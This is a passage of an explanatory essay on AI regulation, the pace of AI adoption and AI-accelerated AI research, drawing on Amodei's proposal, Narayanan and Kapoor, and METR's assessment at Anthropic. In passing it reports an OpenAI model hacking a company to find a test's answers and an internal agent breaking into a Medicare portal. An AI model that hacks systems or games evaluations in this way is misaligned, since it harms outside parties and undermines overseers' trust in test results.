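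It is more realistic for an assessor to repeat a short set of tests for every model, which is roughly what Amodei proposes. But it is hard to know what passing them means. Engineers understand why a wing breaks, and a drug trial compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. Tests of frontier models are much newer. In July, an OpenAI model hacked another company while looking for the answers to one of them.

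The phases of a drug trial may be more useful to copy than its length. A regulator could let a developer offer a model to a few hundred organisations, then to paying businesses, then to everyone, using evidence from each group to decide the next step. Project Glasswing resembled the first phase, but without a regulator. However, patients in a trial agree to take the risk, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted hack may never have used the model.

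### Blocking or reversing a release

Amodei's proposal would make the testing compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could block a model only for one of the four risks in the table, and the law would have to protect developers from political favouritism. In November he extended the proposal to training and to a company's use of its own models. The extension is important because an unreleased model can also do harm, as OpenAI's internal agent did when it broke into the Medicare portal.

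Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported in June that CEO Dario Amodei's proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should police itself.

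Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason to have someone else write the tests, but it doesn't show that testing is a mistake. A threshold based on computing power would exempt small companies. The burden would be greatest for a rival just large enough to cross the threshold, which would face the same tests as Anthropic with less money to prepare.

Regulators may also know too little to make good decisions. Amodei raises this problem himself, and it is why he supported only transparency laws until 2026. Lifland doubts that officials could avoid contested judgement calls, given how immature the science of assessing AI risk is. Amodei argues that the dangers are now clear enough to justify binding rules, with Mythos Preview as his main evidence. His argument is more convincing for hacking than for loss of control, where assessors have less evidence.

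An American veto would not bind foreign developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so blocking a system for longer than that could give China the lead. He would keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, and therefore an international agreement.

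Reversal also isn't always possible. The government could order a company to switch off a model running on the company's own computers, but it couldn't recall one that thousands of people had already downloaded. For models with public weights, permission would have to come before release to be of much use.

Lifland thinks the government should have the power to block models, despite what he calls "many huge problems" with it, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

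## Will AI spread faster than earlier technologies did?

AI has so far spread through American workplaces faster than the computer did and about as fast as the internet. The next stage, in which firms reorganise their work around AI, is slower, and forecasters disagree about whether better AI will shorten it much. Narayanan and Kapoor think it won't. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, thinks it will, mainly because it expects AI to help build far better AI.

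### Limits outside the technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the slowest steps in adopting a technology depend on organisations, laws and habits, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't causing delays, because earlier software had already made them quick. The parts that remain slow are often slow because of regulation.

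Safety testing takes time too. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, because newer methods are harder to understand and therefore harder to test. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

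Developers also have to learn from how people use their products. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the original essay, contrasts Waymo with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars had to learn in real traffic, where expanding too quickly from one round of testing to the next would have endangered people.

Scott Alexander, a doctor and writer who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered these arguments in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones will determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants advice can open ChatGPT. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions,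 and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor interpret medical use differently, citing a survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Other doctors used AI for routine work such as transcribing dictated notes. The 76% and 12% figures are too far apart to measure the same thing, and "clinical decisions" could include looking up a dose. A doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision. Alexander's figures are good evidence that individuals adopt AI without waiting for their employers, but weak evidence that hospitals will soon let it act alone.

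Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought he mostly talked past them. He treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as central to the dispute. They had barely mentioned it, because they think the external limits would remain no matter how capable AI became. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

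### Do benchmarks overstate what AI can do?

Narayanan and Kapoor also think benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. It tests few of the other skills a lawyer needs. They think the tasks that are easiest to score are generally the least like professional work.

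*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) describes a more realistic test, which gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

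A rise of that size can make a useless product profitable. Suppose a firm pays freelancers $1,000 for a project and needs $100 of an employee's time to judge whether the AI's version is good enough. If it isn't, the firm hires a freelancer. With a 2.5% success rate, trying the AI first costs an average of $100 + 0.975 × $1,000 = $1,075, more than going straight to the freelancer. At 41.3%, it costs $100 + 0.587 × $1,000 = $687, a saving of almost a third, not counting the price of the AI.

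Most jobs are harder to hand over to AI than a freelance project, in which the client has already written down what they want. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own research, which are closer to an ordinary job. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

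Epoch AI's trial also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. But when Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%, a large difference that a firm choosing between them on benchmark scores would have missed.

The two tests show AI improving very quickly at self-contained work while still falling short of a good employee. This improvement does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, which is that the effects of AI will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They wrote that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. This makes their forecast robust, but it also means that only evidence about AI's use and effects can count against it.

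### AI as a new employee

Electric motors needed power lines and telephones needed exchanges, but AI reaches its users over the existing internet, so a developer can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they say it removes only one of many delays and has probably made diffusion "slightly faster". They point out that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

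Later events also support the other side. With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The barrier for these users had been a menu, which OpenAI removed with a software update. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. That slowdown was temporary, since Kokotajlo now estimates that billions of people use chatbots regularly.

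Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker", which a firm could bring in much as it hires someone to work from home. Because earlier AI takes a lot of tedious work to integrate, many firms would still not be making full use of it when the remote worker arrived, and adoption would then jump. If he is right, slow adoption today is poor evidence of slow adoption later, because firms are not yet deciding whether to use a drop-in remote worker.

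However, firms often haven't written down the information a new worker needs. For example, an experienced clerk at the insurer may know that one repair company always photographs the damage after starting work. *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's point that much knowledge in organisations is unwritten, while trade secrets and privacy rules keep other information out of AI training. A human recruit picks such things up within months. Alexander expects AI to do so too as it gets better at learning from few examples, and he sees no reason why this ability should stop at the human level.

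A drop-in AI worker might spread quickly because firms would not have to change anything to use it. But firms that changed nothing might get only part of the benefit, as factories did when they installed electric motors but kept their old shafts.

AI could also help firms reorganise, for example by connecting old databases or writing training material. Suppose the insurer takes 24 months to install its claims agent, spending 10 on technical work and 14 on budgets, contracts, legal approval and staff training. If AI makes the technical work ten times as fast, the project takes 15 months, and even if that work took no time, the project would still take 14. To shorten it further, AI would have to help with the other steps, and some of those involve waiting for another person to decide.

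Little evidence in 2025 suggested that AI could install itself. OpenAI was sending engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to fit its models into their work. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as evidence that AI companies have accepted that adoption takes hard work.

### How AI could speed up AI research

AI companies can skip most of these delays when they use their own models, because they face little regulation and are already good at using AI. When AI takes over part of their researchers' work, such as writing code or running experiments, the researchers can test more ideas each month. Some of those ideas make the next model more capable with the same computing power, and that model takes over more of the research. But the researchers use up the easiest ideas, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

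Progress accelerates only if research speeds up by more than the work grows. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each new generation makes research twice as fast. If each generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next one takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, and the one after that takes less than seven. If each generation takes 2.5 times as much work, the next one takes 15 months and the one after that almost 19. In the first case, an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years, so something else, such as a shortage of computing power, would have to limit progress.

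Tom Davidson built a much fuller model of this feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). It also includes the money that companies invest in chips as AI becomes more valuable. His median estimate was about three years between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could perform all of them. This is a forecast of what AI could do, and firms might take much longer to hand over the work.

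Aschenbrenner expected faster change. He estimated that better algorithms were making AI about three times as efficient each year, or 100,000 times in ten years. He thought that once AI could do AI research, a company could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers. Because they would have to share a limited number of computers for their experiments, he assumed they would make progress only about ten times as fast, which would still fit a decade of algorithmic progress into one year.

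Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from overall progress to how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its evaluation of Anthropic. In her account, capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up:

growth in capability = a + c

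Here a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and c is that of training compute. If growth in capability doubles while c stays the same, a has to rise to 2(a + c) − c = 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times its old value. If algorithmic efficiency and compute used to grow equally fast, algorithmic efficiency must now be growing three times as fast as before. If compute grew half as fast as algorithmic efficiency, the multiple is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

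Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that computing power matters as much as labour, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. To make progress two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Because the easiest ideas run out sooner at this pace, she raises her estimate to about ten times.

The result is sensitive to the assumption that the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling that pace would take a 4.8-fold speed-up instead of a ninefold one. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which seems to support Cotra, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

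Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that more research would bring proportionally more progress. The number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years, yet one design, the transformer, had dominated for most of a decade. They cited research showing that new ideas catch on less easily in fields that publish more. They expected AI research to become more automated gradually, with no sudden moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but replies that continuous progress can still be extremely fast.

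### METR's findings at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

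The estimate depends heavily on the method. The table gives the speed-up as a multiple of the earlier pace.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

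METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In either case, the year to October 2026 brought as much progress as 1.4 to 1.9 years at the old rate.

METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain. If the effects of the different causes add together, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On its own, AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

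Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

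The published evidence has weaknesses too. Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on many benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Epoch AI's employees could test whether models are also improving at messier work twice as fast as before by repeating their trial every few months.

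Still, the finding surprised people who had studied the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that outsiders could have missed the acceleration because the scores of Anthropic's public models are also consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. Only the scores of its unreleased models rule this out.

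METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra writes that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the trend continued. That extrapolation uses about twelve months of data, and the analysis that would show whether a bottleneck is near was redacted.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed.

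In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate makes their claim much harder to defend, although people still direct Anthropic's research.

### Google DeepMind's mixed account

Google DeepMind saw no such acceleration in its own work, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

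On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He was using the term loosely, for AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim the process could run on its own, and that he said people would keep overseeing it.

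The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. AI could then be a major factor in progress without accelerating it. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with a faster launch schedule, and Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in just over five weeks. But those versions offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they are not successive advances in capability.

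DeepMind may also have sped up since October, or may use AI less effectively than Anthropic does. METR's finding deserves more weight because Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data, whereas both accounts of DeepMind come from the company itself. But the finding covers only one company, so it doesn't show that every laboratory has doubled its pace.

### Does faster research mean faster adoption?

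Faster research can make adoption start sooner without making it take less time. Suppose that at the old pace of research, AI would be good enough for some hospital task in 2034, and hospitals would then take five years to adopt it, finishing in 2039. If research goes twice as fast from 2026, the AI will be ready in 2030, and hospitals will finish in 2035 because adoption still takes five years.

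Better AI might also shorten the five years, because hospitals could spend less time correcting its mistakes and fewer of their trials would fail. Alexander suggests that AI companies could also use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI system, so they would want people to resist such efforts.

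To find out who is right, researchers could measure how long firms take to get from a first trial of AI to routine use. If firms that start in 2028 take half as long as similar firms that started in 2024, better AI is speeding up adoption itself. If they take just as long, even with much better AI, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that something other than AI's capabilities limits the speed of adoption.

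### Can new firms displace slow ones?

AI could spread without established firms changing, if new firms replace them. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could outcompete more careful organisations. A new insurer, for example, could design its whole business around AI agents and would have no old procedures to replace.

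But even very successful firms take time to grow. A newcomer with 1% of a market that isn't growing needs almost ten years to reach 50% if its sales rise by 50% a year, and more than five if they double every year. A new insurer also needs a licence, enough capital to pay large claims and customers who trust it. Newcomers could therefore displace established firms in much less than the 37 years that factories took to electrify, but rarely in only a year or two. Established insurers might adopt AI sooner for fear of losing customers.

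Competition can also increase the use of AI without producing much benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happens in legal services, where each side uses the time it saves to do more work against the other.

The market share of AI-first firms in an ordinary regulated industry, such as insurance or accounting, would be good evidence of whether established firms' slowness limits how fast AI spreads. If firms founded since 2023 win a tenth of such a market by 2030 with far fewer employees per customer, that slowness matters little. If the new firms mostly sell software to established firms, AI will still spread only as fast as established firms adopt it.

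### Will competition or accidents determine how careful people are?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Alexander's counterexample is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After an untested update in 2025, it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

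Grok and the robotaxi company Cruise had opposite fates, partly because Cruise needed a permit that regulators could suspend, whereas nobody had to approve Grok's return. Accidents are therefore most likely to make people cautious where a regulator can stop the system or the victims can sue, and competition has more influence where neither is possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as both a prediction and a prescription. *Lab vs. Life* makes a similar distinction. It predicts no fast path to highly general AI, but treats continued human supervision as a choice. If firms abandon supervision, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast will have been wrong, though their advice might still have been good.

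Firms' reactions to a serious accident would be better evidence than what they say in advance. Suppose an AI agent at a large bank wrongly froze thousands of accounts. If other banks had reduced their agents' authority a year later, without a new law, market forces would be working as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If they had instead gained customers by giving their agents more authority, competitive pressure would have outweighed the market's incentives for caution.

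### Physical and regulated work

Both sides expect AI to spread more slowly in factories than in software. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that industry has more barriers, especially if firms have to build robots and refit factories. But it thinks firms can overcome these barriers with AI's help.

Alexander objects to treating self-driving cars as evidence of a permanent limit on how fast AI can spread, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months and an AI that learned as efficiently would not need two decades of feedback. This is a fair point about learning, but a driver must also be shown to be safe. A teenager can get a licence after a short test partly because examiners have long experience of how human learners turn out. A new driving system still has to build a safety record over many millions of miles. Faster learning would not make those miles unnecessary, although better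 simulations might persuade a regulator to accept fewer.

It would help to measure how much new data a robot needs to learn an unfamiliar factory job, and how long the factory then takes to use the robot routinely. If robots learn from a few hours of demonstration and factories adopt them within two years, AI's spread in physical work will not lag far behind its spread in software. If robots learn quickly but remain in pilot projects for a decade, something other than the technology will have caused the delay.

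Such a delay would matter less to Alexander than to Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. The project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, over a year earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted.

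*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another critique, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion, and that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI, which could still become more transformative than any earlier technology. A contract or a weekly chatbot session is also only evidence of use. A better guide to how much power AI has gained in armies and ministries would be whether they let it make decisions or only draft them.
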